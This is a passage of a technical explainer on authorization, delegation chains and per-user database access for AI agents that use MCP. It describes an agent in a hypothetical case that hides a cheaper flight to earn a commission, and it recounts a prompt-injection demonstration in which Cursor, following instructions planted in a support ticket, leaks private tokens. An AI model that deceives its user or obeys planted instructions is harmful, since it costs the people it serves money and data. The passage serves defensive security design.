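Using separate tokens can still be unsafe if the server in the middle handles consent poorly. Suppose a company runs an MCP server that lets agents read calendars held by another provider. The server uses one fixed client ID with the provider for every agent's requests. It is an OAuth proxy because it runs one authorization flow with the agent and another with the provider.

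An attacker can turn such a server into a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone not entitled to it:

1. Dana connects her travel assistant in the normal way. The provider asks whether the calendar server may read her calendar, and it stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she agreed.
2. The attacker registers a client with the calendar server, giving a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
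3. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts an authorization flow for this client.
4. Dana clicks the link. The calendar server sends her browser to the provider under the usual client ID.
5. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The calendar server sends a code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now read Dana's calendar through the server.

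PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker started the flow and knows the secret. The provider acted correctly, since Dana did agree to give the calendar server access. The provider has no information about the clients behind that server, so only the calendar server can detect that this client is new.

To prevent this, the calendar server must show its own consent page before it sends anyone to the provider. It must record which clients each user has approved. For a new client, the page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. The server must set the cookie that allows the flow to finish only after Dana approves, since otherwise the attacker could craft a link that bypasses the page.

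The MCP guidance notes that this attack still works against servers that allow dynamic registration. Moving to CIMD wouldn't prevent it, because attackers can publish a metadata file about as easily as they can register a client. A proxy that accepts any such file needs the same consent page.

### How an employer can approve access for its staff

In a company where employees use dozens of services, it becomes a burden for them to approve a consent page for every client and every server. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets the employer decide on access instead. It relies on the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work applications.

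Suppose Dana's trip is for work and her employer supplies the travel assistant. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* guide describes a process that would work like this:

1. An administrator adds the airline's MCP server to the list of approved servers at the identity provider and chooses which employees may use it.
2. Dana logs in to the assistant with her work account. The identity provider gives the assistant an identity assertion, a signed statement of who has logged in.
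3. The assistant sends this assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the airline. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If Dana's group may use the airline, it issues a second signed statement, an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG).
4. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the airline's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
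5. The assistant calls the airline's MCP server with the access token, and the server makes its usual checks.

Dana logs in once and never sees a consent page from the airline. The ID-JAG identifies her, the assistant and the airline's authorization server, and it can also specify the MCP server and the permissions requested. It is short-lived. The sample in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), expires after 1,000 seconds.

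An ID-JAG is easy to mistake for an access token. Archestra's *ID token vs ID-JAG vs MCP access token* warns that the identity provider returns it in a field called `access_token`. If a client sent it directly to the MCP server by mistake, the server's audience check would fail, because the ID-JAG names the authorization server as its audience.

Under the draft, the airline's authorization server can refuse an ID-JAG from the employer's identity provider or grant fewer permissions than the ID-JAG lists. But the airline must already trust that provider for logins, so the arrangement suits business customers better than someone booking a holiday.

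The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The Model Context Protocol's announcement listed Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and seven services, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, among the servers.

Removing the consent page also changes what a token proves. The airline can see that the token is for Dana, but her employer allowed the access. She may not know that the assistant can book flights in her name.

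### What the specification leaves to others

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a developer can follow the specification and still run a server that anyone can call. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the client starts them and communicates with them directly. The OAuth rules don't cover these servers, which should instead take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings the computer passes to a program when it starts.

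The credential is often an API key for another service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services people want to connect don't support OAuth, so users have to give the MCP server a long-lived key. The key often sits in a configuration file, where an attacker may find it.

The specification also leaves the airline to decide which actions a valid token should allow. The airline chooses which scope each tool requires, and it has to write its own rules for any finer restriction, such as Dana's $400 limit.

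### How many MCP servers ask for a token?

The most widely quoted figures are from the security company Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to use the software. About 30% were not real MCP servers. Of the rest, 88% mentioned credentials: 53% used static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model couldn't classify the other 26.4%.

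These figures describe published code, not servers in use, and the sample favoured popular repositories. The unclassified group is large, so the true share for OAuth could be much higher. More importantly, Skverer mainly asked which credentials a server needs to reach other services. A server might hold an API key for a database and still answer requests from anyone, so the 88% is not the share of servers that check their callers.

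Scans of the internet come closer to measuring that. On 28 April 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services that its scanner could reach, of which 11,379 listed at least one tool. They included 61 services for travel and booking. Censys didn't run any of the tools, and a server may show its list to everyone but require a token to run a tool. The count also leaves out servers the scanner couldn't reach, so it can't show what proportion of all servers are open.

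Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* also reports what happened when researchers called some of the tools. They found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments they looked at, and about one in six environments with MCP had at least one MCP server exposed to the internet. Of the exposed servers, about 70% showed their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without any login. The 42% is a better guide to missing checks than the 70%, although some servers offer public data on purpose. Wiz put the share that exposed a sensitive system at about 10%. The researchers didn't try tools that write or delete data, so they couldn't confirm how many of those would have worked.

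Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all the exposed servers it found used the original 2024 version of the protocol, which didn't include authorization. But Censys found 89.4% of its services on the March 2025 version, which does include it. Both results may partly reflect which version the scanner proposed, since a server that supports several versions normally agrees to the one the client proposes. Even a server on a newer version doesn't necessarily require a token.

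Open servers are also hard for the companies that run them to detect. Wiz points out that a server with stored credentials sends its database the same well-formed request for a stranger as for a legitimate user, so the company's logs show no failed logins.

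## How can a request show on whose behalf an agent acts?

The token Dana approved for the assistant doesn't identify the search agent, which joined the task later, and the assistant must not lend that token to it. But if the search agent uses only its own credentials, the airline can't connect the request to a customer. The search agent therefore needs a token that identifies both itself and Dana, and ideally the assistant that gave it the job. The sequence of grants from Dana through the assistant to the search agent is called a delegation chain.

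### Trading one token for another

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), the standard by Jones and colleagues, can provide such a token. For Dana's flight, it could work like this:

1. The assistant sends the airline's authorization server the token that Dana approved. It asks for a new token with the search agent as its audience and permission only to search.
2. The assistant sends the search agent the task and the new token.
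3. The search agent trades that token for one that the airline's MCP server will accept.
4. The search agent calls the MCP server.

The request in the third step looks roughly like this, without the encoding, the search agent's login as a client and the entries that give the token types:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.airline.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
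&resource=https://mcp.airline.example/mcp
&scope=flights:search
&subject_token=...
&actor_token=...
```

The `subject_token` represents the person the request is for. Here, it is the token the search agent received from the assistant. The `actor_token` represents the party that will act, so the search agent puts its own credential there. The authorization server must validate both. Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce impersonation.

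If the server agrees, it issues this token, which the search agent presents to the airline:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.airline.example/mcp",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "client_id": "https://search-agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "flights:search",
  "exp": 1796482800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://search-agent.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example"
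    }
  }
}
```

Dana is the subject. The outer `act` entry identifies the search agent, which is the current actor, and the nested entry identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one. The expiry time is 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026.

The authorization server can omit `act`, so a token without it doesn't prove that no agent is involved. The server also has to recognise the search agent, which belongs to another company. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the programs that request token exchanges, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

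The server also needs evidence that the assistant meant to involve the search agent. In this example, the token's audience provides some, because the assistant asked for a token intended for the search agent, and the server can refuse to exchange it for anyone else. The standard also defines a `may_act` entry, which identifies a party that is authorized to become the actor. But the standard leaves the trust model to each deployment, so some servers may skip these checks.

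### Names the airline can log but not act on

The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level entries and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only".

Suppose the airline has stopped dealing with the travel assistant because of too many disputed charges. The inner `act` entry names the assistant, but under the standard, the airline's MCP server must not use that entry to refuse the request. It also must not give an unfamiliar search agent extra access because a trusted partner started the chain.

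The second restriction makes sense because the nested entries only identify actors. An expiry time or an audience has no meaning inside `act`, and the assistant's entry doesn't record what Dana allowed the assistant to do or what the assistant allowed the search agent to do. The agents don't have to sign their entries, so the airline relies on the authorization server for the whole history. A service that granted access because of a respected name deep in the chain would be trusting something it couldn't check. Refusing a request because of a name it distrusts seems less risky, but the standard makes no exception for that.

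In a chain of six agents, the service must ignore the first five when it decides on access. The authorization server can be stricter, because it can refuse a token exchange that would add an agent it doesn't accept. This works well if one server handles every exchange. When the chain passes from one company's authorization server to another's, the second has to rely on the information it receives from the first.

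Services also can't reliably tell how many actors are in a chain by counting its layers, because an agent that exchanges its own token twice, for example to change the audience, may appear twice in a row. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain across several exchanges. Their draft defines six profiles to provide such rules. One discloses the full chain, while others disclose part of it or only one actor.

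### How authority shrinks along the chain

Attenuation is the rule that each link of a chain may narrow the authority it received but never widen it. Let P₁ be the set of actions that Dana allows the assistant, P₂ the set that the assistant allows the search agent, and so on. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times at which these grants expire. Then for every link *i*:

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ ≤ tᵢ

Each link's permissions are a subset of the previous link's, and it expires no later than that link. So no agent in the chain can do anything Dana didn't allow the assistant to do. Price limits follow the same rule. "Book for up to $400" is the set of all bookings that cost $400 or less, so a grant of up to $300 is a subset of it, but a grant of up to $500 is not.

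Suppose Dana lets the assistant search and book for up to $400 until 18:00, and the assistant passes on only the search permission, until 15:00:

| Link | Permitted actions | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the assistant | Search; book for up to $400 | 18:00 |
| The assistant to the search agent | Search | 15:00 |

The search agent can look for flights at 14:30. If it tries to book a $380 flight then, the airline should refuse because the assistant didn't pass on permission to book, even though the price is within Dana's limit. A search at 16:00 should also fail because the search agent's permission has expired, even though Dana's own grant is still valid. If the search agent gives a helper permission to search until 17:00, that link breaks the rule because it would outlast the search agent's own permission.

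The rule compares each grant only with the one it came from. Suppose the assistant delegates to two booking agents and allows each to spend up to $400. Both grants are proper subsets of Dana's. If each agent buys a $380 ticket, together they spend $760 of Dana's money without breaking the rule. To enforce a total, some system has to track the agents' combined spending.

Token Exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation, because it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The client asks for a scope, and the authorization server decides what to issue. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse. The old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the standard doesn't require it to. The airline can't check whether each token was narrower than the last, because the token it receives contains only the final scope and expiry. It has to trust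 the authorization server to have made that comparison at each exchange.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In a second design, the assistant narrows the token itself without contacting an authorization server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced an early version in 2014, called macaroons. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code, which nobody can compute without the key. The airline has a secret key K and gives the assistant a grant with this code:

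c₀ = HMAC(K, grant)

To add a restriction, the assistant uses the old code as the key for a new one:

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "search only")

It then sends the search agent the grant, the restriction and c₁, but keeps c₀ to itself. The search agent can add a further restriction by using c₁ as a key. It can't remove "search only", because that would require c₀, which it can't work out from c₁. When the request arrives, the airline starts from K, recomputes each code in order and compares the last one with the code in the token.

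The main weakness of macaroons, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*, is that anyone who checks one needs the secret key and could use it to forge another. This doesn't matter much if the airline issues and checks its own tokens. But if the car-hire company also has to check them, it could create grants in Dana's name.

Biscuit, a newer token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks. The first sets out the original authority, and each holder can append a block with further restrictions. Anyone with the first signer's public key can verify the token, but that key can't create a new one. The restrictions are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and a request has to satisfy the rules in every block. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are what three blocks allow, the request must fall within all of them:

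P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

So adding a block can leave the authority as it was or reduce it, but can't increase it.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit for its longer chains. It adds a way to find each agent's public key and a way to send tokens with MCP calls. Dana's chain might look like this in simplified form:

```text
Block 0, signed by Dana's system
  actions:   flights:search, bookings:create
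  budget:    40000 cents
  max_depth: 3
  expires:   18:00

Block 1, signed by the travel assistant
  delegate:  search agent
  actions:   flights:search
  budget:    0 cents
  expires:   15:00
  context:   "find Dana a flight for at most $400"
```

The `max_depth` entry limits the chain to three delegation blocks after the first block. Every delegation block must also give a reason in `context`, though the protocol only requires that this field not be empty. When the search agent finishes, it can add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost of the work. By default, only the search agent signs this block, so it could report a false cost.

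In Prakash's walkthrough, "the human's system" signs block 0. If the travel company runs that system and holds the key, the chain starts with the company's claim that Dana asked for a flight. The airline also needs to know that this key belongs to the customer it calls `dana-4471`. With OAuth, Dana makes that connection by logging in to the airline herself. An AIP deployment would need a comparable step before the airline let an agent use her account.

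### Asking a server or narrowing offline

Prakash measured AIP on one Apple computer. A simple token for a single delegation took 356 bytes and an average of 0.049 milliseconds to verify with the Rust software, or 0.189 milliseconds with the Python version. For longer chains, size and checking time grew steadily:

| Delegation blocks | Size (Rust) | Time to verify (Rust) | Time to verify (Python) |
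|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 bytes | 0.188 ms | 0.110 ms |
| 5 | 2,448 bytes | 0.745 ms | 0.447 ms |

Prakash also ran ten tests in which one agent passed a task to another and both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Creating, narrowing and verifying the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. The language model took nearly all the remaining time.

These results show that the time it takes to check signatures is not a reason to avoid long chains, but they don't show that AIP is faster than Token Exchange. Prakash didn't compare it with an OAuth server, and all the network traffic stayed on one machine. A service can also check a signed OAuth token locally in much the same way. AIP saves time mainly before that check, because an agent can narrow a token without waiting for an authorization server. That could matter if an assistant starts hundreds of short-lived helpers, but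 much less if it uses one search agent.

Narrowing a token offline also works when the authorization server is down or doesn't know the new agent. But nobody reviews the new grant, and Dana may not learn that the assistant has brought in another company. With Token Exchange, the airline's server handles every new link and can refuse an agent it has blocked. AIP mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour, because its first version has no working way to withdraw them sooner.

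The two designs also place trust in different parties. With Token Exchange, everyone trusts the authorization server. If an attacker takes it over, or if it has a faulty rule, it can issue a token with too much authority and a false history, and the airline will accept it. With AIP, the airline can verify each grant itself, so a malicious search agent can't widen the authority it received, but the airline still has to trust whoever signed the first block. Both designs also rely on the assistant to limit the search agent's authority. If the assistant passes on Dana's full authority under AIP, or requests too broad a token under Token Exchange, the search agent will be able to make bookings.

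An investigator can use the central server's log of every exchange it handled, but the airline's token contains only the names. An AIP token contains the names, the permissions at each step and the stated reasons, all signed. This gives the investigator more evidence, but it also reveals more about Dana's plans to every service that receives the token. Nested `act` entries can record the original chain in Token Exchange, so Prakash is wrong to write that it leaves no such record. The criticism is still partly fair, because the entries are optional and omit what each party allowed.

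Prakash also tested AIP against six kinds of attack, 100 times each. AIP stopped all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The tokens didn't stop agents from delegating more times than `max_depth` allows or leaving `context` empty, which is unsurprising because AIP introduced the rules against both. A separate and more useful set of 100 tests checked whether a later block could widen the scope, budget or expiry of an earlier one. Both versions of the software rejected every attempt.

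An AIP budget is only a ceiling for one token. When a call arrives, the verifier checks that the declared budget isn't negative, but the software running the agents has to track what the agents spend. AIP therefore wouldn't stop the assistant's two booking agents from spending $760 between them.

For Dana's flight, Token Exchange seems the better starting point, because the airline's login system can already identify her. AIP is more attractive when agents from many companies work together and no single authorization server can identify them all. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing methods suit a single trust domain and a few steps, but don't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across companies. Prakash suggests that the two designs could be combined, with OAuth authenticating the connection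 and AIP authenticating the delegation chain.

### Proposals for putting agents into OAuth

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an early proposal by South, Marro and colleagues, would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for agents, so that a service could check both who the agent is and who delegated authority to it. It would also turn permissions in everyday language into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. For example, Dana's request for a flight at no more than $400 would become a rule with a price limit, though someone would still have to check that the rule matched what she meant.

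*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) focuses on consent. When the assistant sends Dana to the airline's login page, it would add a `requested_actor` entry identifying the agent that needs access, so Dana could approve that particular agent. When the assistant exchanged the resulting code for a token, it would include an `actor_token` to authenticate the agent. The token it received would record the path from Dana through the assistant to the agent.

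A service could also start this process by refusing a request, so the airline could ask for Dana's consent when the search agent first calls. This would give her a say over an agent she otherwise wouldn't hear about. But she would see another consent page for each new agent, often with a company name she doesn't recognise. The draft has had no new version since August 2025, and the IETF lists it as expired. Drafts expire after six months without an update, so expiry doesn't mean the IETF rejected the idea.

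*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that everyone fill in the existing entries the same way. `sub` would always identify the person or organisation that gave the authority, `act.sub` the agent using it, and `client_id` the application registered with the authorization server. Another entry, `sub_profile`, would show what kind of entity each is, so the airline could tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. This seems easier to adopt than a new token format, but the airline would still depend on the authorization server to fill in the entries truthfully.

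Token Exchange is a published IETF standard. The drafts by Prasad, Thilina and McGuinness are individual submissions, which anyone can post without the IETF's endorsement.

### Recording what each agent passed on

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) start from a case much like Dana's. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault.

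In their design, the user's software, the agents and the services each record their own part, and a shared trace number links the records. When the assistant hires the search agent, it would create a delegation record like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "trace-dana-17",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "travel-assistant"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "search-agent"},
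  "scope": ["flights:search"],
  "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-12-05T15:00:00Z"}
}
```

This contains the permission and expiry that a nested `act` entry leaves out. The access token could also carry a `delegation_chain` that lists Dana and the agents in order. The list is for linking records, and the `act` entries remain the chain that the authorization server signs for. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to collect the records, because an agent that keeps its own log can't prove to outsiders that it hasn't falsified the log. For important actions, a transparency log would also make it hard for anyone to change or deny a record later.

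IETF work on this question is still at an early stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic needs its own working group, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at IETF 127 in November. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the proposed group's scope and charter and barred presentations of draft solutions.

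Some steps in a delegation chain may not use OAuth. Sweeney (2026) replied to the May proposal by asking how the chain should continue when one step uses a cookie, an API key or a service's own session token. Dana's booking has this problem if the airline's MCP server connects to the database with one shared password. The request to the server identifies Dana, the assistant and the search agent, but the server's request to the database identifies only the server's account.

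### What a valid chain proves

A valid chain provides different evidence depending on its design. With Token Exchange, the airline knows that its authorization server linked Dana to the search agent and recorded the assistant as an earlier actor. With AIP, it knows that the holders of certain keys passed on specific permissions. Neither chain shows that a particular action serves Dana's purpose.

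Suppose Dana asks for the cheapest direct flight under $400. The search agent, which has permission only to search, finds one for $310 and another for $385. It reports only the $385 flight because it earns a commission on that fare. The assistant then books that flight with the authority Dana gave it. Every signature is valid, each grant is narrower than the last, and the price is below her limit, but Dana pays $75 more than she needed to.

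Attenuation can't prevent this, because the search agent never exceeded its authority. Prakash says AIP isn't meant to prevent agents from misusing permitted tools or colluding with each other. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise say that their architecture doesn't ensure that the model behind an agent is aligned. The architecture also can't help if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude.

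Independent records could still help Dana find out what happened. If the airline's record showed that it returned both flights and the assistant's record showed that it received only one, an auditor could trace the missing flight to the search agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the records for investigations after the event, so the comparison would support Dana's complaint but would not have stopped the purchase.

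## How can a database tell one agent's user from another's?

A database can tell users apart only if the program that queries it identifies the user behind each query, and many programs don't. The airline's MCP server usually queries the booking database under a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Dana's queries then reach the database under the same account as every other customer's.

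### One account and a pool of connections

A database normally checks a caller's credentials when the caller opens a connection, not each time it sends a query. Opening a connection takes time and memory, so servers keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for incoming requests. One connection may carry a query for Dana and, a few milliseconds later, a query for a customer named Omar.

Sharing database connections works best when they all use the same login. PgBouncer, a program that manages pools of connections to PostgreSQL databases, keeps one pool per database if the administrator sets a fixed user, and otherwise a separate pool for each user. The fixed user has to serve all customers, so it tends to have broad privileges. The database's log also records every query under that user. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, writes of such setups that "the employee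 who asked has dropped out of the picture".

An ordinary booking website often has the same arrangement, but it keeps customers apart in its own code. Its developers write each query in advance with a condition such as `WHERE customer_id = $1`, and the website fills in the logged-in customer's ID. A reviewer can read all the queries before launch and check that each includes the condition.

If an agent writes its own SQL, a reviewer can't check every query in advance. The agent may leave out the condition that limits a query to its user's data, or reach the same data through a table nobody considered. Oracle's *Deep Data Security Technical Brief* concludes that access control in the application becomes less reliable when agents generate SQL, and that the database should enforce the rules. Oracle sells a product that does this, but the argument applies to other databases too.

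Another answer is to stop agents from writing SQL. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that offers agents a defined set of entities, with permissions for each role, and hides the database's structure. Developers can review that set in advance, but the agent can't use any data they left out.

### What the database can check

There are four common ways to give the database more to go on than one all-purpose account:

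| Remedy | What the database verifies | What it takes on trust from the MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each user | The user's database password or certificate | That the server chose the right login for this request |
| A user identity set on the connection | The service account's credential | Who the user is |
| A user token exchanged for a database credential | The token's signature, audience and expiry | That the query belongs to the request that came with this token |
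| A login for the agent, with a narrow role | The agent's credential | Which user, if any, the agent is working for |

Separate logins are the simplest to understand and work well for a company with fifty analysts, but they are awkward for an airline with 10,000 customers. PgBouncer by default allows up to 20 connections for each pair of user and database, so those customers could in theory open 200,000 connections. The MCP server would also need a way to log in as each customer. If it stored all their database passwords, an attacker who took over the server could log in as any of them.

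### A policy that returns only Dana's bookings

The second remedy keeps the shared account and relies on row-level security, in which the database itself decides which rows of a table a query may touch. In PostgreSQL, the airline could set it up like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE bookings (
  id          int PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id text NOT NULL,
  city        text NOT NULL
);
INSERT INTO bookings VALUES
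  (1, 'dana-4471', 'Lisbon'),
  (2, 'omar-2093', 'Oslo'),
  (3, 'dana-4471', 'Denver');

CREATE ROLE mcp_server LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON bookings TO mcp_server;

ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_bookings ON bookings
  FOR SELECT TO mcp_server
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id', true));
```

Here, `app.customer_id` is a custom setting that the MCP server fills in on its connection. PostgreSQL evaluates the `USING` expression for each row and returns only the rows for which it is true. For Dana's request, the server takes her customer number from the token it has verified and runs:

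```sql
SET app.customer_id = 'dana-4471';
SELECT id, city FROM bookings ORDER BY id;
--  1 | Lisbon
--  3 | Denver
```

The query doesn't filter by customer, yet Omar's booking doesn't appear. If nobody has set a customer on the connection, the query returns no rows.

Now suppose the MCP server logs in as `booking_admin`, a service account that can read the table and has an attribute called `BYPASSRLS`:

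```sql
SET app.customer_id = 'dana-4471';
SELECT id, city FROM bookings ORDER BY id;
--  1 | Lisbon
--  2 | Oslo
--  3 | Denver
```

The policy still exists, but PostgreSQL doesn't apply it to this account. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, superusers and roles with `BYPASSRLS` always bypass the policies. A table's owner also bypasses them unless the owner sets `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. The exemption for owners is easy to overlook, because an application that created its own tables usually owns them. PostgreSQL gives no error or warning, so the developer may not notice until one customer sees another's data.

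Even with the right account, the database can't verify that the request is for `dana-4471`. This is dangerous if the MCP server runs SQL that an agent wrote, because the agent's SQL can change the setting to Omar's number before it reads the table. Allowing only `SELECT` statements doesn't prevent this, since PostgreSQL's `set_config` function can change the setting from inside a `SELECT`. The remedy is much safer when the MCP server writes the queries and the agent supplies only values such as a date or a destination.

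### A setting left behind in the pool

Pooling can also make the policy return the wrong person's rows. In PgBouncer's transaction mode, a program has a connection only for the length of one transaction, and a statement sent by itself counts as a whole transaction. So the `SET` and the `SELECT` for one request may run on different connections:

```sql
-- Connection A, for Dana
SET app.customer_id = 'dana-4471';

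-- Connection B, for Omar
SET app.customer_id = 'omar-2093';

-- Connection A, for Omar
SELECT id, city FROM bookings ORDER BY id;
--  1 | Lisbon
--  3 | Denver
```

The MCP server set the customer correctly both times, and Omar's agent still received Dana's bookings. The same thing can happen without PgBouncer if the server reuses a connection and one piece of code omits the `SET`.

PgBouncer's compatibility table lists `SET` as "never" working with transaction pooling. In session pooling, the default, PgBouncer clears a connection's settings after the client disconnects, but in transaction pooling it doesn't unless the administrator enables this, so one client's settings can leak to the next. Version 1.26.0, released in September 2026, fixed this kind of leak for some built-in settings by tracking those whose values PostgreSQL reports to clients. On recent PostgreSQL versions, these include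 the setting that makes transactions read-only by default. The fix doesn't cover custom settings such as `app.customer_id`, which PostgreSQL doesn't report.

The usual fix is to put both statements in one transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = 'omar-2093';
SELECT id, city FROM bookings ORDER BY id;
--  2 | Oslo
COMMIT;
```

PgBouncer keeps a transaction on one connection, and `SET LOCAL` lasts only until the transaction ends.

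Supabase, a hosting platform built on PostgreSQL, uses the same basic method, but its policies can read the contents of the user's access token. Supabase's *Token Security and Row Level Security* shows policies that test both the user and the application's `client_id`. The airline could use this to let the travel assistant read Dana's bookings while hiding her saved cards from every application except its own website. The scopes Dana approves at login control only which profile details an application receives, so the developer has to write a policy for each table.

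Supabase's policies read the token's contents from a setting called `request.jwt.claims`, which developers following the documentation set by hand when they test a policy. PostgreSQL doesn't check the token's signature when it reads this setting, so the software in front of it must have already checked it.

### Giving the database a token

With the third remedy, the MCP server uses token exchange to trade Dana's token for one meant for the database. Microsoft calls its version On-Behalf-Of and supports it in SQL MCP Server. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares it with using a service account, through either a password or an identity that the cloud platform manages. With On-Behalf-Of, the server connects as the user, so the database's log records the user instead of the account or the application.

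To prevent the leak between Dana and Omar, Microsoft keeps a separate pool of connections for each user, which brings back some of the overhead of separate logins. The software also refuses any configuration that combines On-Behalf-Of with caching, because a cached answer for one user might otherwise go to another. The feature works only with Microsoft SQL databases and Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, so it suits a company's employees better than an airline's customers.

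The log also has a field for the application that connected on the user's behalf. In Dana's case this would be the airline's MCP server. The search agent, which made the request, wouldn't appear, so an investigator would still need the MCP server's records to identify it.

Oracle's Deep Data Security, a feature of Oracle AI Database 26ai, lets users share a pool of database connections. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the application attaches two tokens to its queries, one identifying the user and one showing that the application may use the database. The database checks the signature, audience and expiry of both, much as an MCP server checks an access token. It then replaces the service account's privileges with the user's until the application releases the connection. The service account needs little more than permission to connect.

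An attacker who controls the MCP server may have both tokens and the database password for any customer whose agent is active at the time, although Oracle says that nobody can bypass this mechanism because a caller needs all three. The mechanism is still an improvement on `app.customer_id`, which would let the same attacker choose any customer. Applications can also switch on extra roles for a single query, for example to show a manager total sales without the individual orders. For that query, the database again has to trust the application to use the extra access properly.

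### A narrow role for the agent

Sometimes the database doesn't need to identify the user. Stevens describes a company agent that uses four MCP servers. The agent searches documents with the employee's authority, so it finds only what the employee could read, but it queries BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, under its own identity. Its BigQuery tasks read a fixed set of tables, and filtering the rows for each employee would have required extra machinery.

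Flight searches are similar, because Dana and Omar can see the same flights. The MCP server could run the search agent's queries under a role that can read the `flights` table and nothing else:

```sql
CREATE ROLE flight_search LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON flights TO flight_search;
```

This role can't read `bookings`, whatever SQL the agent writes, unless someone has given everyone access to that table. The airline would then need per-user access only for requests that involve a customer's own data.

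The role is also read-only, which protects the flights from changes but would do much less to protect private data. A read-only role on `bookings` couldn't cancel Dana's trip, but without a row policy it could read every passenger's itinerary. Once the agent has the rows, the database can't stop it from sending them in an email or a web request.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an agent with a privileged database credential could expose private data. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the set-up, a customer-support system on Supabase. A developer used Cursor, an AI coding tool, which reached the database through Supabase's MCP server:

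1. The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the AI model. The attacker's own database role was tightly restricted.
2. The developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, so the model read the instructions (an attack known as prompt injection).
3. Cursor read a private table called `integration_tokens`. It could do so because it was using `service_role`, an account that skips all row-level policies.
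4. It added the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

This was a demonstration, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security. That is true in the sense that, as in the `booking_admin` example, the policy was in force but didn't apply to the account.

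According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the human support staff in the demonstration used a role with no access to sensitive tables. If Cursor had used that narrower role to list the tickets, its attempt to read `integration_tokens` would have failed. Passing the developer's identity to the database would not have helped, because the developer was presumably entitled to read that table.

Read-only mode, which Supabase already recommended, would have blocked the last step because, as Willison points out, it stops the agent from sending data out by writing to the database. The agent could still have read the tokens, though, and Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in that mode.

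Supabase wrapped query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them, and it experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice became never to connect an agent directly to production data. In its documentation, Supabase now also tells developers not to give the MCP server to customers, because the server runs with the developer's permissions. For customers, the company offers a separate server that works through an application's ordinary API.

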